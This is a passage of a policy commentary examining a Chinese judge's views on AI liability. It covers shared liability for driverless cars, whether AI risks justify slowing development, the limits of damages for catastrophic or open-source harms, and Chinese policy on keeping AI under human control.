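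The interviewer also asked what the rule would mean for more advanced driverless cars, but the written account includes no answer from Shen. The Opinions don't provide for shared liability in fully automated driving, because there is no driver. Zhang Li, the law dean at China University of Political Science and Law, told An that people in the car might still have a duty to supervise it, but that this would have to be seen in practice. A related draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the NPC Standing Committee on 25 August 2026, would make carmakers responsible for traffic violations that occur while the self-driving function is on.

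### Which risks would justify slowing down?

A reasonable reading of Shen's formula is that China would be less safe if it were poor or technologically dependent, so anyone who proposes a restriction should consider that danger too. The chapter's history of missed industrial revolutions supports this reading. Taken literally, the formula means that no danger from AI could justify stopping its development, because stopping would always be more dangerous. Shen probably doesn't mean that, since he accepts rules that prevent some uses, and in Paris he wanted duties to vary with risk.

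But taking the harm from delay into account doesn't show that it is always the greatest harm. A three-month delay to a new model might cost its developer a lot of money. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be, and whether testing would reveal it. Shen has not said how he would weigh these factors, and the seat-belt comparison doesn't help, since a seat belt protects people in a crash without slowing the car.

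The rules he praises also work mainly after something has gone wrong. The prospect of paying damages can make companies careful in advance, and Article 3 strengthens this incentive by taking their precautions into account. This should work fairly well for defamation, fake videos and most car crashes, where the victim is identifiable and a company can afford to pay.

Liability works less well for very large harms. A company with assets of 1 billion yuan might release a system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 100 billion yuan of damage. The expected damage is 100 million yuan, but the company cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most 1 million yuan. The threat of lawsuits gives it little reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Fault liability weakens the incentive further if the failure is so new that nobody could have been expected to prevent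 it.

Open-source models raise a similar problem. Shen treats developers' lack of control over later uses as a reason to excuse them, but it is also a reason for more care before release, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The court hints at this in its general principles, where it tells judges to consider how open and closed models differ in how far their risks spread and how well anyone can control them.

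Some of this is outside the court's job. Judges settle disputes and can't license models, so an interview about their work would naturally focus on liability. Chinese policy on severe risks goes beyond liability. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The written account of Shen's interview mentions neither loss of control nor any of these measures.

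He has come closest to an answer in the chapter's discussion of controllability, where he and Liu present closed-road tests for self-driving cars and the power to halt a malfunctioning trading algorithm as ways to keep AI under control. Both measures can delay or stop a product before anyone sues. He has not said whether developers of the most powerful general models should have to pass a similar test before release.
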